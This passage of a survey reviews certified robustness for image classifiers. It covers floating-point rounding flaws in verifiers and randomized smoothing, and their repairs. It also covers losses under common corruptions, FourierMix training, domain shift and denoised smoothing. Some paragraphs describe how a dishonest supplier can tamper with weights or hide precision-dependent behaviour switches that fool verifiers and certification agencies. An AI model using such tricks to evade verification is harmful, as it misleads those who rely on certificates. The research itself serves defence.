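Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked an exact verifier, MIPVerify. They kept ε fixed and darkened a test image until the verifier only just certified it. They then took the worst point the verifier could find in the ball and applied random changes of around 10⁻⁷. They tested 32 images from each of two data sets with five ways of computing a convolution, and found false certificates in 82 of the 320 cases. CROWN, an incomplete certifier based on linear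 relaxations, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds are too loose to certify images so close to the limit of robustness.

Loose bounds probably do not explain the low rate for β-CROWN. The network in that experiment had a single hidden unit and positive hidden weights, which makes it linear on images, so the certifier's bounds had little looseness to absorb rounding errors. The result is weak evidence about how β-CROWN behaves on larger networks.

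Loose bounds reduce the risk of false certificates but don't remove it. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a formally verified Lipschitz certifier that computes in exact fractions, so rounding errors could arise only in the network. He found false certificates for all three image models, but in 32-bit arithmetic the radii of these certificates were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. He also searched for two ordinary 8-bit images that would refute a certificate at the radii for which the models were designed, 0.141 to 0.3, and found none.

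The result changed when Murray altered the weights to add a million to the output of every unit in the last hidden layer and cancel it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, this has almost no effect on the scores and none on the Lipschitz constants. But in 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so rounding removes much of the signal. The MNIST model's accuracy was still 98.33 per cent, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found another 8-bit image within ε that the model labelled differently. With similar changes, he refuted 204 certificates on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images, and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9 per cent of those issued for CIFAR-10).

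### Rounded noise in randomized smoothing

Jin and colleagues also attacked randomized smoothing and report success on up to 21.11 per cent of images, although each certificate had a permitted failure probability of only 0.1 per cent. That rate was for σ = 7 and 100 noisy copies, and it fell to 4.79 per cent with 10,000 copies. With σ = 1 and 10,000 copies, the attack succeeded on one image in 2,115. Sampling error is a more likely cause than rounding. The attack tried 1,000 altered versions of each image and counted any change of label as a success, and a close vote among 100 random copies can change by chance. Using more copies makes these chance changes rarer but would not remove a rounding error. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how sampling error and rounding interact.

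*Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) shows that rounding can invalidate the certificates of randomized smoothing. The proof by Cohen and colleagues relies on two nearby inputs being able to produce the same noisy copies, so that a classifier cannot determine which input a copy came from. With rounding, some copies can come from only one of the inputs. On the three-digit computer, adding noise to 5.00 can give 0.01 or 0.02 but never 0.0123, whereas adding noise to 0 can give 0.0123. A classifier that receives 0.0123 can therefore rule out 5.00 as the source.

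"Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics" describes a classifier that returns 1 if subtracting a number a from its input and adding it back gives exactly the original input, and 0 otherwise. For a = 210/255, nearly every noisy copy of a passes this test, and the standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.26 around a. Yet the smoothed classifier gives a different label at 0, which is only 0.82 away. The paper uses the same method to construct a classifier for a two-class version of CIFAR-10. Its certified robust accuracy is 100 per cent at radius 3 on 1,000 test images, although every one of those images has an adversarial example within distance 1.

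### Repairs and their cost

Jin and colleagues propose computing the radius with rounded interval arithmetic. The certifier replaces every number with a range, rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, and returns the lower end of the final range. In the three-digit example, √2 lies between 1.41 and 1.42, so 2/√2 lies between 1.40 and 1.42. The certified radius is then 1.40, safely below the true radius of 1.4142.

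They proved that the repair works for any certifier built entirely from operations with such interval versions. On random linear classifiers, it reduced the attack's success rate to zero in both threat models. They did not test it on neural networks or report running times. Each operation must produce two bounds, and a multiplication may need four products, so the arithmetic takes several times as much computation. The certified radius shrinks negligibly for a linear formula, but the intervals widen over the many operations in a deep network. The repair covers rounding in the certifier's own arithmetic, but not rounding when the network classifies the altered input.

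Murray accounts for both. Let m be the computed margin over a rival label at x, and L the most that this margin can change per unit of distance in real arithmetic. His check requires, for every rival,

m − L·ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0.

E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at x, and E₂ bounds it at every point within ε of x. Both are needed because the Lipschitz constant applies only to the network in real arithmetic. The proof therefore uses E₁ to bound the real margin at x from the computed one, the Lipschitz constant to bound the real margin at x′, and E₂ to bound the computed margin at x′. A second version tightens the bounds before release by also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring the difference. The table gives certified robust accuracy for networks that run in 32-bit arithmetic.

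| Data | ε (ℓ2) | Rounding ignored | Rounding included | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The loss is large on CIFAR-10 because the error bounds grow with the length of the input vector, which is about 200 times ε for that dataset. A network of the same design for handwritten characters, where the ratio is 35, lost about one point. Certification takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop. The check rejects every certificate that Murray had refuted and certifies nothing on the tampered models at their standard radii. In 16-bit arithmetic, where the relative error is about 8,000 times as large, it certifies nothing on any model.

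For smoothing on images, Voráček and Hein repair the flaw by rounding every noisy pixel to a whole brightness level before the network receives it, which removes the trace in the last digits. They also draw these levels directly, using random integers and probabilities computed to high precision, so no uncontrolled rounding occurs. If the certifier reuses the same noise for all images, the time per CIFAR-10 image rises only from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds. On 500 test images, certified accuracy differed from the standard procedure by at most 0.4 percentage points. In the example with a = 210/255, the certified radius falls to 0.6, which no longer reaches the point at 0.

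### Which tools account for rounding

Most current verifiers do not fully account for rounding errors. According to Murray, α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA, NeVer2 and NNV assume real arithmetic, both in the network and in their own calculations. PyRAT uses rounded intervals for its own calculations. ERAN, FMIPVerify and QNNVerifier also account for rounding in the network. But ERAN's fast 32-bit mode certified at most 0.02 per cent of images correctly on four of the five models in Murray's comparison, and FMIPVerify has been demonstrated only on much smaller networks.

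Another approach is to translate the network into program code and apply general software verifiers, which can model floating-point operations exactly. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares eight of them on 912 tasks. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 375 in its best configuration, but also 69 wrong ones. ESBMC in its basic configuration gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, and ran out of time or memory on the other 750.

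Even a verifier that accounts for rounding must model the arithmetic that the deployed network uses. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0 because the computer rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴, but in 64-bit arithmetic it equals 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) hid such sums in an MNIST network and used the result to switch its behaviour. One version is 98.11 per cent accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. They tested ten configurations of eight verifiers, including ERAN's, on networks whose behaviour switched at a precision the verifier did not use, and none detected the switch reliably.

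The order of addition can also serve as a trigger. In one of the networks tested by Szász and colleagues, increasing the number of images processed together on a graphics card from 1 to 10 raised accuracy from 0.11 to 98.11 per cent. All the verifiers detected the problem in that network. They all missed it in a subtler network, but that network's trigger was not activated in any of the eight environments tested. Szász and colleagues conclude that a verifier must be tailored to the deployment environment. Murray's error bounds remove the gap caused by the order of addition, because they hold for any order within a given number format, but they do not cover specialised hardware that departs from the standard rounding rules.

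### What a user loses

Rounding errors do little harm to the user if the network was honestly trained and runs in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. Suppose a system checks that every input is certified at radius ε, and an attacker moves a clean input by at most ε to get it across the decision boundary. If the clean input was at distance d from the boundary, the altered one is at most ε − d beyond it, so the check can pass the wrong label only if the certifier overestimates the radius by at least d. With errors around 10⁻¹³, the clean input must lie within about 10⁻¹³ of the boundary, where its label was close to arbitrary anyway. The attacker also needs pixel values with many decimal places, which an ordinary 8-bit image file cannot store. Published scores are hardly affected, because a test image is wrongly counted as certified only if its true radius falls short of ε by less than the error.

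None of this protects a user who receives the network from someone else. Murray's tampered models show that a dishonest supplier can make the rounding errors as large as necessary, and the images that refute the certificates are then ordinary 8-bit files. Voráček and Hein describe how a company might use their construction to deceive a certification agency whose test images it knows. The company would combine their rigged classifier, which would decide only on the test images, with a normal network that handles all other inputs. The product would work as usual and pass the test with large but false certified radii. The agency would not issue those certificates if it used Voráček and Hein's corrected sampling procedure.

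## Certified radii on corrupted images

Even a sound certifier with exact arithmetic covers only a small neighbourhood of one image, and an ordinary change in lighting, weather or focus can take the image far outside it. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 values on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding 0.1 to every value raises each by about 25 brightness levels and usually leaves the subject easy to recognise. If no value reaches the top of the scale, it moves the image by an ℓ2 distance of

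√3072 × 0.1 ≈ 5.5.

Brightening an ImageNet image by 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale changes all 150,528 of its values and moves it an ℓ2 distance of about 39. Certified radii are mostly around 1 or less. With noise of standard deviation σ = 0.25, the sampling procedure of Cohen and colleagues cannot certify a radius above about 0.95. That radius covers a uniform brightening of four pixel levels out of 255 on CIFAR-10 and less than one level on ImageNet.

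More noise raises that limit but helps little. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) reports certified radii on CIFAR-10 for values of σ from 0.12 to 3.00. As σ increased, the average radius, which counts wrong predictions as zero, rose to around 0.5 and then fell to 0.32. The average among correctly classified images kept rising, but only to 1.80, about a third of the distance in the brightness example. Dividing 0.32 by 1.80 shows that only about 18 per cent of predictions were still correct at the highest σ.

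In the ℓ∞ norm, the same brightening is a change of only 0.1, which some certificates cover. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) compared deterministic methods of certified training. Its best networks reached a certified robust accuracy of 94 per cent on MNIST digits at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, the best result was 35.4 per cent at a budget of 8/255, which is less than a third of the 25-level brightening.

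A certificate for a clean photograph therefore does not cover the same scene in fog. A certificate that a sound certifier computes for the foggy image itself is still true. However, fog can lower the share of inputs on which the prediction is both correct and certified, by making predictions wrong or by shrinking the radii of the correct ones.

### Measuring the loss

The standard test images for such changes come from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). Its ImageNet-C benchmark applies 15 computer-generated corruptions to ImageNet's validation images, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions include noise, blur, weather and digital faults such as heavy JPEG compression. CIFAR-10-C does the same with CIFAR-10's small images. Developers are supposed to train only on ordinary images, so that the network is tested on corruptions it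 wasn't trained on.

Sun, Mehra and colleagues certified smoothed classifiers on these images in *A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing under Common Corruptions* (2021; peer-reviewed version 2022). They sorted the corruptions into three groups by spatial frequency, or how quickly brightness varies across an image. High-frequency changes differ from pixel to pixel, while low-frequency changes spread over large areas.

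- The high-frequency group contains three kinds of noise, pixelation and JPEG compression.
- The mid-frequency group contains four kinds of blur and an elastic distortion.
- The low-frequency group contains fog, frost, snow, brightness and contrast.

The table gives the average certified radius for networks trained on images with Gaussian noise, as Cohen and colleagues recommended. The percentages in brackets show how much the radius shrank relative to clean images. The noise level σ was 0.25 for the two CIFAR data sets and 0.5 for ImageNet. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in a hundred classes.

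| Test images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.461 | 0.238 | 0.600 |
| All corruptions | 0.363 (−21%) | 0.169 (−29%) | 0.256 (−57%) |
| High-frequency | 0.435 (−6%) | 0.208 (−13%) | 0.385 (−36%) |
| Mid-frequency | 0.353 (−23%) | 0.182 (−24%) | 0.228 (−62%) |
| Low-frequency | 0.301 (−35%) | 0.131 (−45%) | 0.155 (−74%) |

Sun and colleagues report an overall loss of about 30 per cent for both CIFAR data sets, which fits CIFAR-100 but is too high for CIFAR-10. The loss on ImageNet is far larger than on either. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an earlier version of the benchmark paper, warned that results on 32 × 32 images do not predict robustness on larger ones. The small losses on CIFAR-10 are therefore a poor guide for systems that process full-sized photographs.

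Two training methods designed to increase certified radii did not reduce the relative drop in radius on corrupted images. Sun and colleagues also tested SmoothAdv, which adds adversarial training on the noisy copies, and MACER, which adds a loss term that rewards a large certified radius. On CIFAR-10, the average radius fell from 0.519 to 0.411 with SmoothAdv and from 0.539 to 0.426 with MACER. Both drops were 21 per cent, the same as with plain noise training. On the low-frequency group, the drops were 37 and 36 per cent, slightly larger than with plain noise training.

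Because smoothing takes so much computation, Sun and colleagues certified samples of only 500 images for each corruption at each severity on the CIFAR sets, and 350 on ImageNet. One ImageNet model still required 26,250 certificates, which would take 33 days at the 110 seconds per certificate that Cohen and colleagues reported.

### Fog and contrast

In the appendix to *A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing under Common Corruptions*, the results for individual corruptions vary widely within the low-frequency group.

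| Corruption | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | 0.600 |
| Brightness | 0.439 | 0.419 |
| Snow | 0.394 | 0.148 |
| Frost | 0.347 | 0.170 |
| Fog | 0.187 | 0.013 |
| Contrast | 0.137 | 0.027 |

Fog and contrast account for most of the difference between the groups. The other three corruptions average 0.393 on CIFAR-10 and 0.246 on ImageNet, slightly better than the mid-frequency group on both. Brightness does little damage on CIFAR-10, even though it can move an image far. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 also moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 5.5, and the noise corruption in the benchmark lowers the average radius only to 0.448. The distance from the clean image shows that the old certificate no longer applies, but it does not predict how well the classifier will do on the corrupted image.

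An average radius also limits the share of images that can have a useful certificate. If a share p of the images are correctly classified with a radius of at least ε, the average is at least p · ε, so

p ≤ (average certified radius) / ε.

At most 5.2 per cent of ImageNet images in fog can be classified correctly with a certified radius of 0.25 or more. At most 2.6 per cent can have a radius of 0.5, which would guarantee that an attacker with a budget of 0.25 could not force a rejection. A system that abstains when the radius is below 0.25 would therefore be almost useless in fog like this, even without an attacker.

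Sun and colleagues write that losses of this kind make the guarantees "useless". That is fair for foggy ImageNet images but too strong for the other cases. At radius 0.25 on CIFAR-10, smoothed 110-layer networks had a certified robust accuracy of 65.4 per cent on clean images, 53.4 per cent on corrupted images and 44.6 per cent on images with low-frequency corruptions.

How much the user loses depends on what happened to the remaining images, which the average radius doesn't show. The average falls in the same way whether a correct prediction loses its certificate or the network certifies a wrong one. A run-time check sends the input to a fallback in the first case but lets the error through in the second. Sun and colleagues chose not to report ordinary accuracy for their smoothed models, so their results don't show how often each happens.

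### The effect of training on noise

Sun and colleagues attribute the weakness to the noise used in training. Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine stripes, and the strength of each pattern is its amplitude. In natural images, amplitude is roughly proportional to 1/f, where f is the pattern's frequency, so a pattern ten times as fine has about a tenth of the amplitude. Gaussian noise is equally strong at every frequency, so it hides the fine detail but barely affects the broad patterns. A network trained on noisy copies therefore learns to ignore fine detail and rely on broad patterns, which fog and low contrast alter.

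The idea comes from research on ordinary accuracy. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) compared an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with one trained on Gaussian noise and one trained on adversarial examples. They added a single wave pattern with an ℓ2 norm of 4 to each image and measured the error rate at every frequency. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The other two made far fewer errors at high frequencies but somewhat more at the lowest. When the added noise contained only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network's error rate was less than half that of the others.

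Yin and colleagues also changed a model's reliance on fine detail directly, by placing a filter in front of it that removed high frequencies. The filter improved accuracy on noisy and blurred images and reduced it on foggy and low-contrast ones. This is better evidence of a cause than the comparison of training methods, because the filter changes little besides the frequencies available to the model. Yin and colleagues also cite an earlier result in which adversarial training lowered accuracy on the most severe contrast corruption from 85.66 to 55.29 per cent.

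Sun and colleagues repeated the wave test with smoothed classifiers, recording the average certified radius instead of the error rate. They used the same length of 4 and certified 200 images for each frequency. For all three training methods, the average radius stayed below 0.3 from low to middle frequencies and was high near the top of the range. The wave patterns come from no existing benchmark and do not reduce the contrast of the original image, so the result supports the frequency explanation beyond the two corruptions that dominate the low-frequency group.

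Still, frequency does not explain everything. Yin and colleagues trained a network with random noise that had the same average strength as fog at each frequency. Its accuracy on foggy images fell from 96.1 to 90.9 per cent at the mildest severity and from 74.3 to 46.3 per cent at the most severe, although the network did become more robust to single low-frequency patterns. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) points out that low frequencies dominate natural images, so random changes to them destroy the regularities that make an image look natural. Noise training can remove a network's reliance on fine detail with a modest loss of accuracy, but networks still need the broad patterns to classify images.

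### Whether the images are simply harder

Sun and colleagues call the fall in average certified radius a methodological shortcoming, because they argue that the corrupted images must still contain the information needed to classify them. They tested three leading models for CIFAR-10-C, none of them certified, and found that accuracy stayed consistently high in all three frequency groups and at every severity.

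The case is weaker for ImageNet, where the largest losses occurred, because that comparison used only small images. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that adjust a model's internal representation of an image, leaves out the highest severity of ImageNet-C because the damage often hides the object and makes classification impractical. The ImageNet averages of Sun and colleagues include that severity, so part of the 57 per cent loss probably comes from pictures that no classifier could label reliably.

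Geometry is another reason a low-contrast image can be easy to recognise but hard to certify. Suppose two images from different classes have the same average brightness and lie 10 apart in ℓ2 distance. If a classifier labels both correctly, their certified radii can add up to at most 10, since no point can lie inside both certified balls. Cutting contrast to a tenth moves every pixel value nine tenths of the way towards the average, which leaves the images 1 apart and lowers the limit to 1. A model without certificates can learn to restore the contrast and may lose little accuracy, but the lower limit applies to every certifier.

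Smoothing has a second difficulty, because the certifier adds the same noise whatever the contrast. When only a tenth of the contrast remains, noise of σ = 0.25 hides as much of the image as σ = 2.5 would at full contrast. A network that first restored the contrast would have to recognise images under noise of σ = 2.5, and any radius certified on the restored image would be only a tenth as large when measured on the low-contrast image.

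Fog also reduces contrast, while uniform brightening leaves the distances between images unchanged unless pixel values reach the top of the scale. The ranking in the table for single corruptions is consistent with this account. The high accuracy of uncertified models therefore shows that the images are recognisable, but not that a large certified radius was available. It is unclear how much of the loss on fog and contrast better training could recover, and Sun and colleagues do not separate the effect of reduced contrast from that of noise training.

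### FourierMix and consistency training

As a remedy, Sun and colleagues proposed FourierMix, a method of altering training images so that the changes cover all frequencies in proportion to what each image contains. It assumes that the developer does not know which corruption will occur, which rules out a certificate for a named transformation such as rotation. For each altered image, the method takes these steps:

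1. Split the image into wave patterns by a Fourier transform, which gives an amplitude and a phase (the position of the wave) for each frequency.
2. Multiply each amplitude by a random factor. At the mildest setting the factor lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and at the strongest between 0.4 and 1.6.
3. Shift each phase by a small random amount, with a strict limit because phase carries most of the recognisable content.
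4. Turn the result back into an image and blend it with a randomly transformed copy of the original, for instance a rotated one.
5. Repeat the process several times, average the results with random weights, and blend the average with the original image.

The multiplication in the second step is the main difference from Gaussian noise and from the fog-like noise that failed for Yin and colleagues. It changes strong frequencies in the image more than weak ones, so the altered image keeps roughly the spectrum of a natural image.

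FourierMix is used with an extra training loss term that rewards consistent predictions. For each training image, the procedure makes two FourierMix versions, then makes two noisy copies of the original and of each version. The extra term penalises differences between the network's label probabilities for the two noisy copies of the same image, and differences between the average probabilities for the three images. The first penalty directly helps smoothing, because a larger majority among noisy copies gives a larger radius.

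Consistency training also works without FourierMix. An earlier method, which Sun and colleagues used as a baseline, applies it only to noisy copies of the original image. The table gives average certified radii.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C, all | CIFAR-10-C, low-frequency | ImageNet-C, all | ImageNet-C, low-frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.461 | 0.363 | 0.301 | 0.256 | 0.155 |
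| Noise and consistency | 0.535 | 0.439 | 0.346 | 0.395 | 0.220 |
| FourierMix without consistency | 0.455 | 0.388 | 0.326 | not reported | not reported |
| FourierMix and two-level consistency | 0.535 | 0.460 | 0.384 | 0.397 | 0.239 |

The full method raised the average radius on CIFAR-10-C by 0.097, or 27 per cent. Consistency training alone raised it by 0.076, nearly four fifths as much, and FourierMix alone raised it by 0.025. On ImageNet-C, consistency training alone reached an average of 0.395, so the altered images added almost nothing overall, although they helped somewhat on the low-frequency group.

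On CIFAR-10, consistency training alone raised the radii for both clean and corrupted images, but radii for the low-frequency group were still 35 per cent below those for clean images, the same gap as with plain noise training. Adding FourierMix narrowed the gap to 28 per cent and left the clean radius at 0.535. The abstract's claim that FourierMix helps "eliminate" the bias goes too far, since Sun and colleagues themselves describe closing the gap between high and low frequencies as an open problem. For ImageNet images corrupted with fog, the average radius rose only from 0.013 to 0.039.

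A benchmark with a fixed list of corruptions can also overstate the benefit of a training method whose transformations happen to resemble them. Sun and colleagues tested AutoAugment, a set of image transformations that an automatic search selected for ordinary accuracy. Adding it to noise training without a consistency term raised the average radius on CIFAR-10-C from 0.363 to 0.372, but lowered it from 0.314 to 0.304 on a second benchmark, whose ten corruptions were chosen to look different from the first 15. The full FourierMix method reached 0.419 on the second benchmark, compared with 0.393 for consistency training alone.

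To test the whole range of frequencies, Sun and colleagues built 192 further test sets for each of the CIFAR data sets, with noise centred on 16 different frequencies. On the CIFAR-10 versions, FourierMix had an average radius 11.8 per cent higher than AugMix, an older method of blending altered images, when both used the two-level consistency term. Sun and colleagues also designed FourierMix, which manipulates images in the frequency domain as the new test sets do, so the tests could favour it. They answer that the formulas and the visible patterns differ. The second benchmark is more independent evidence, because other researchers designed it.

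Adapting the network after release did not help. One common method recalculates the network's internal normalisation from the corrupted images it receives in use, and another also adjusts the network to make its predictions more confident. On CIFAR-10-C, they lowered the average radius from 0.363 to 0.356 and 0.357 respectively. Adaptation would also complicate the guarantee, since each certificate applies only to the network as it was when the certifier ran.

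These corruptions are all simulated, and each image gets only one. Real fog obscures distant objects more than near ones, often comes with poor light, and affects every frame for hours. The averages also weight 15 corruptions and five severities equally, whereas a particular camera might operate mostly in fog or hardly ever in it. An operator who expects a certain kind of weather would learn more from the results for that weather than from the overall average.

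### Deterministic certifiers

Sun and colleagues found that corruption also reduced the certified accuracy of an improved version of CROWN-IBP, which trains and certifies networks by combining interval bounds with linear relaxations. Its bounds were too loose to certify anything useful for the 110-layer network, and it could not handle ImageNet, so the comparison used an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. The table gives certified robust accuracy at radius 0.25.

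| Method, 18-layer network | Clean | All corruptions | High-frequency | Mid-frequency | Low-frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | 39.1% | 32.0% | 37.0% | 34.2% | 24.9% |
| Smoothing, noise training | 65.0% | 52.4% | 61.6% | 52.9% | 42.8% |
| Smoothing, FourierMix | 67.8% | 55.7% | 62.5% | 58.5% | 46.2% |

CROWN-IBP and noise-trained smoothing lost almost the same share of their clean scores: about a fifth over all corruptions, a twentieth on the high-frequency group and a little over a third on the low-frequency group. CROWN-IBP does not depend on Gaussian noise in training, so noise cannot be the full explanation. A more general explanation is that training with noise, adversarial examples or bounds teaches a network to ignore small changes in every direction, and a change of a given length is large compared with the fine detail in a natural image but small compared with its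 broad patterns. The shrinking distances at low contrast would also affect every certifier. However, results from one network design on one data set are weak evidence for a general rule, and Sun and colleagues did not test Lipschitz networks.

More recent results on deterministic training concern ordinary accuracy. Mao and colleagues tested digit networks on MNIST-C, a set of digits with 15 types of corruption. The networks had been trained with six certified methods and two forms of adversarial training, at ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.3. They divided each network's accuracy on the corrupted digits by its accuracy on the clean ones and compared this ratio with that of an ordinarily trained network. Certified training improved the ratio on many corruptions, including one that reduces the digit to its outlines. Both certified and adversarial training failed on brightness. They found a similar pattern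 on CIFAR-10-C.

The failure on brightness contrasts with the smoothing results on CIFAR-10, where brightness did less damage than any other weather or lighting change. The networks certified at 0.3 provably withstand any brightening of up to 0.3 on about 94 per cent of digits, so a serious failure must come from larger changes. Digit images are also unusual in having bright strokes on a black background, and a network can learn to treat any bright area as part of a stroke. The conflict is a reason not to assume that a ranking of corruptions on one data set holds on another.

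Mao and colleagues are more hopeful than Sun and colleagues about what certified training does for corrupted images, but they measured different things. Mao and colleagues tested whether a certified network keeps more of its accuracy than an ordinary one. Sun and colleagues tested how much of its certified radius a network keeps, and an ordinary network has almost no certified radius to begin with. A certified network's answers could stay correct while its margins shrink, so it could do well on the first measure and badly on the second. An operator needs the first measure if the system answers every input, and the second if it abstains when it has no certificate.

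Mao and colleagues found no strong relation between a method's rank in certified robust accuracy on clean digits and its rank on corrupted ones. An operator who expects fog or glare therefore has to test candidate models on images with those corruptions before choosing between them.

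## Certified classifiers on new domains, behind denoisers and with detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Fog and blur change how an image looks. In data from a new source, called a new domain, the features that go with each label can also change, and a classifier that relied on those features then makes mistakes that no pixel-level certificate rules out. A classifier can also receive unfamiliar images because another component of the system alters them first, even when nothing outside the system has changed.

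### Features that stop predicting the label

Qiao, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness*, attribute the loss of certified radius on new domains to features that are only correlated with the label in the training data. Their causal graph separates the causal factors C, such as the shape of an object, from non-causal features S, such as its colour or background. An image X contains both, but only C determines the label Y. The domain D affects how often a given S occurs with a given Y. They assume that the relation between C and Y is the same in every domain.

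Their clearest example is a coloured version of MNIST in which the classifier has to separate the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. In the two training domains, the low digits are mostly green and the high ones mostly red, so colour alone gives the right label for 80 per cent of images in one and 90 per cent in the other. In the test domain, it is right for only 10 per cent. In the second data set, the classifier has to recognise a smile in photographs of faces, and the misleading feature is blond hair. In the third, it separates animals from vehicles, and the misleading feature is whether the picture is clip art or a sketch. In both, the link between the misleading feature and the label also reverses in the test domain.

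One smoothed classifier, trained with the consistency term, behaved almost exactly like a colour rule. It gave a correct certified answer on 12.1 per cent of the test digits, and 10.3 per cent still had a certified radius of 0.45, close to the maximum of 0.46 for σ = 0.12. These certificates are valid because a small change to the pixels does not turn a red digit green, so the classifier's predictions are stable even though most of them are wrong.

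The method of Qiao and colleagues, called GLEAN, trains an encoder to extract features that predict the label equally well in all training domains. It uses an existing technique, invariant risk minimization, with the loss

Σ_d [ R_d + λ · (slope of R_d when all scores are multiplied by w, at w = 1)² ],

where R_d is the prediction loss in domain d. The slope is zero when the classifier has the right level of confidence for that domain. A colour rule should be 80 per cent confident in one training domain and 90 per cent in the other, so no single level suits both and the penalty discourages the rule. Digit shape is equally reliable in both. The method therefore needs training domains in which the misleading feature has different strengths. If colour were right 90 per cent of the time in both, the penalty could not tell it from shape.

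To certify a prediction, GLEAN adds noise to the encoder's output instead of to the image, which gives a certified radius for the features. The encoder is 1-Lipschitz, so the same radius holds for the image. Only one linear layer follows the encoder and there are two labels, so this radius is the distance from the features to a flat boundary. A developer could compute it with one division, without drawing 100,000 noisy copies.

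The table gives certified robust accuracy in the test domain at σ = 0.12. The baselines are smoothed classifiers trained with plain noise, MACER, SmoothAdv or the consistency term, and each baseline entry shows the best result among them.

| Test domain and method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.45 | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, best baseline | 27.2% | 10.5% | 10.3% | 0.052 |
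| Coloured digits, GLEAN | 64.3% | 53.2% | 38.6% | 0.247 |
| Faces, best baseline | 31% | 26% | 20% | 0.122 |
| Faces, GLEAN | 62% | 51% | 38% | 0.233 |
| Animals and vehicles, best baseline | 33% | 28% | 27% | 0.127 |
| Animals and vehicles, GLEAN | 63% | 43% | 23% | 0.209 |

GLEAN's gains over the baselines are large, but the baselines are weak. Each test domain is split evenly between two classes, so a classifier that always gave the same label would be right half the time. Its certified radius would always be the maximum, giving an average of about 0.229. GLEAN barely exceeds that on digits and faces and falls short of it on animals and vehicles. At σ = 0.25, the constant classifier would average 0.476, while GLEAN reached 0.410, 0.377 and 0.275. The average certified radius is therefore a poor measure for a task like this. Accuracy at radius 0 is better evidence that GLEAN learned something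 that transfers to new domains, although the scores for the last two data sets are all whole percentages, which suggests samples of only about 100 images.

None of the baselines was trained against misleading features, so the comparison does not show that certification and invariance need to be combined in this way. When Qiao and colleagues removed the invariance penalty, GLEAN's results fell on all three data sets. Removing the Lipschitz constraint made little difference on the digits and improved the scores on animals and vehicles, but without the constraint, a radius for the features gives no radius for the image.

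Their claimed theoretical guarantee across domains depends on the encoder's features. The theorem implies that two images get the same label and radius if the encoder gives them the same features, which is true of any encoder. Whether a green 3 and a red 3 get the same features depends on the training, and there is no certificate that they will.

### A shift created by the denoiser

Most pretrained classifiers do badly on the noisy copies that randomized smoothing requires, so denoised smoothing removes noise from each copy before classifying it. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues proposed doing this with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator that learns to estimate the noise in an image. A developer can then combine a pretrained diffusion model and a pretrained classifier without further training.

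Hedayatnia and colleagues show that the cleaned copies still differ from the images on which the classifier was trained. Suppose the system adds noise σε to an image x, and the diffusion model estimates ε as ε̂. After one denoising step the classifier receives

x + σ(ε − ε̂).

If the estimate were perfect, the cleaned copy would be x itself. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the cleaned copies differed more from the originals as σ increased, both in ℓ2 distance and on a measure of perceptual difference. They were still closer to the originals than the noisy copies were, so the denoiser helps. Hedayatnia and colleagues call the remaining difference a covariate shift, meaning the inputs have changed but the correct labels have not.

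The certificate remains valid because smoothing works with any base classifier, and the denoiser and the pretrained classifier together form one. However, denoising errors can change the vote. At σ = 0.5, if bad denoising lowers the leading label's share of the noisy copies from 90 to 80 per cent, the certified radius falls from 0.64 to 0.42. If the errors favour a wrong label, the system can certify that label.

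More denoising steps do not necessarily help. Hedayatnia and colleagues note that errors accumulate over several steps, and *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* reports that extra steps add variance. In that paper's ImageNet tests, voting over five denoised versions, instead of one, raised certified accuracy but lowered accuracy on clean images.

Carlini and colleagues had improved their results by fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images. Hedayatnia and colleagues make this training harder by drawing random noise for each training image and adjusting it slightly in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss after denoising. They then fine-tune the classifier on the resulting image with its true label. They leave the denoiser unchanged because retraining a diffusion model takes far more computation. The table gives certified robust accuracy in the ℓ2 norm, with the best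 noise level for each entry.

| Data and radius | Pretrained classifier | Fine-tuned on random noise | Fine-tuned on harder noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 61.4% | 69.6% | 69.6% |
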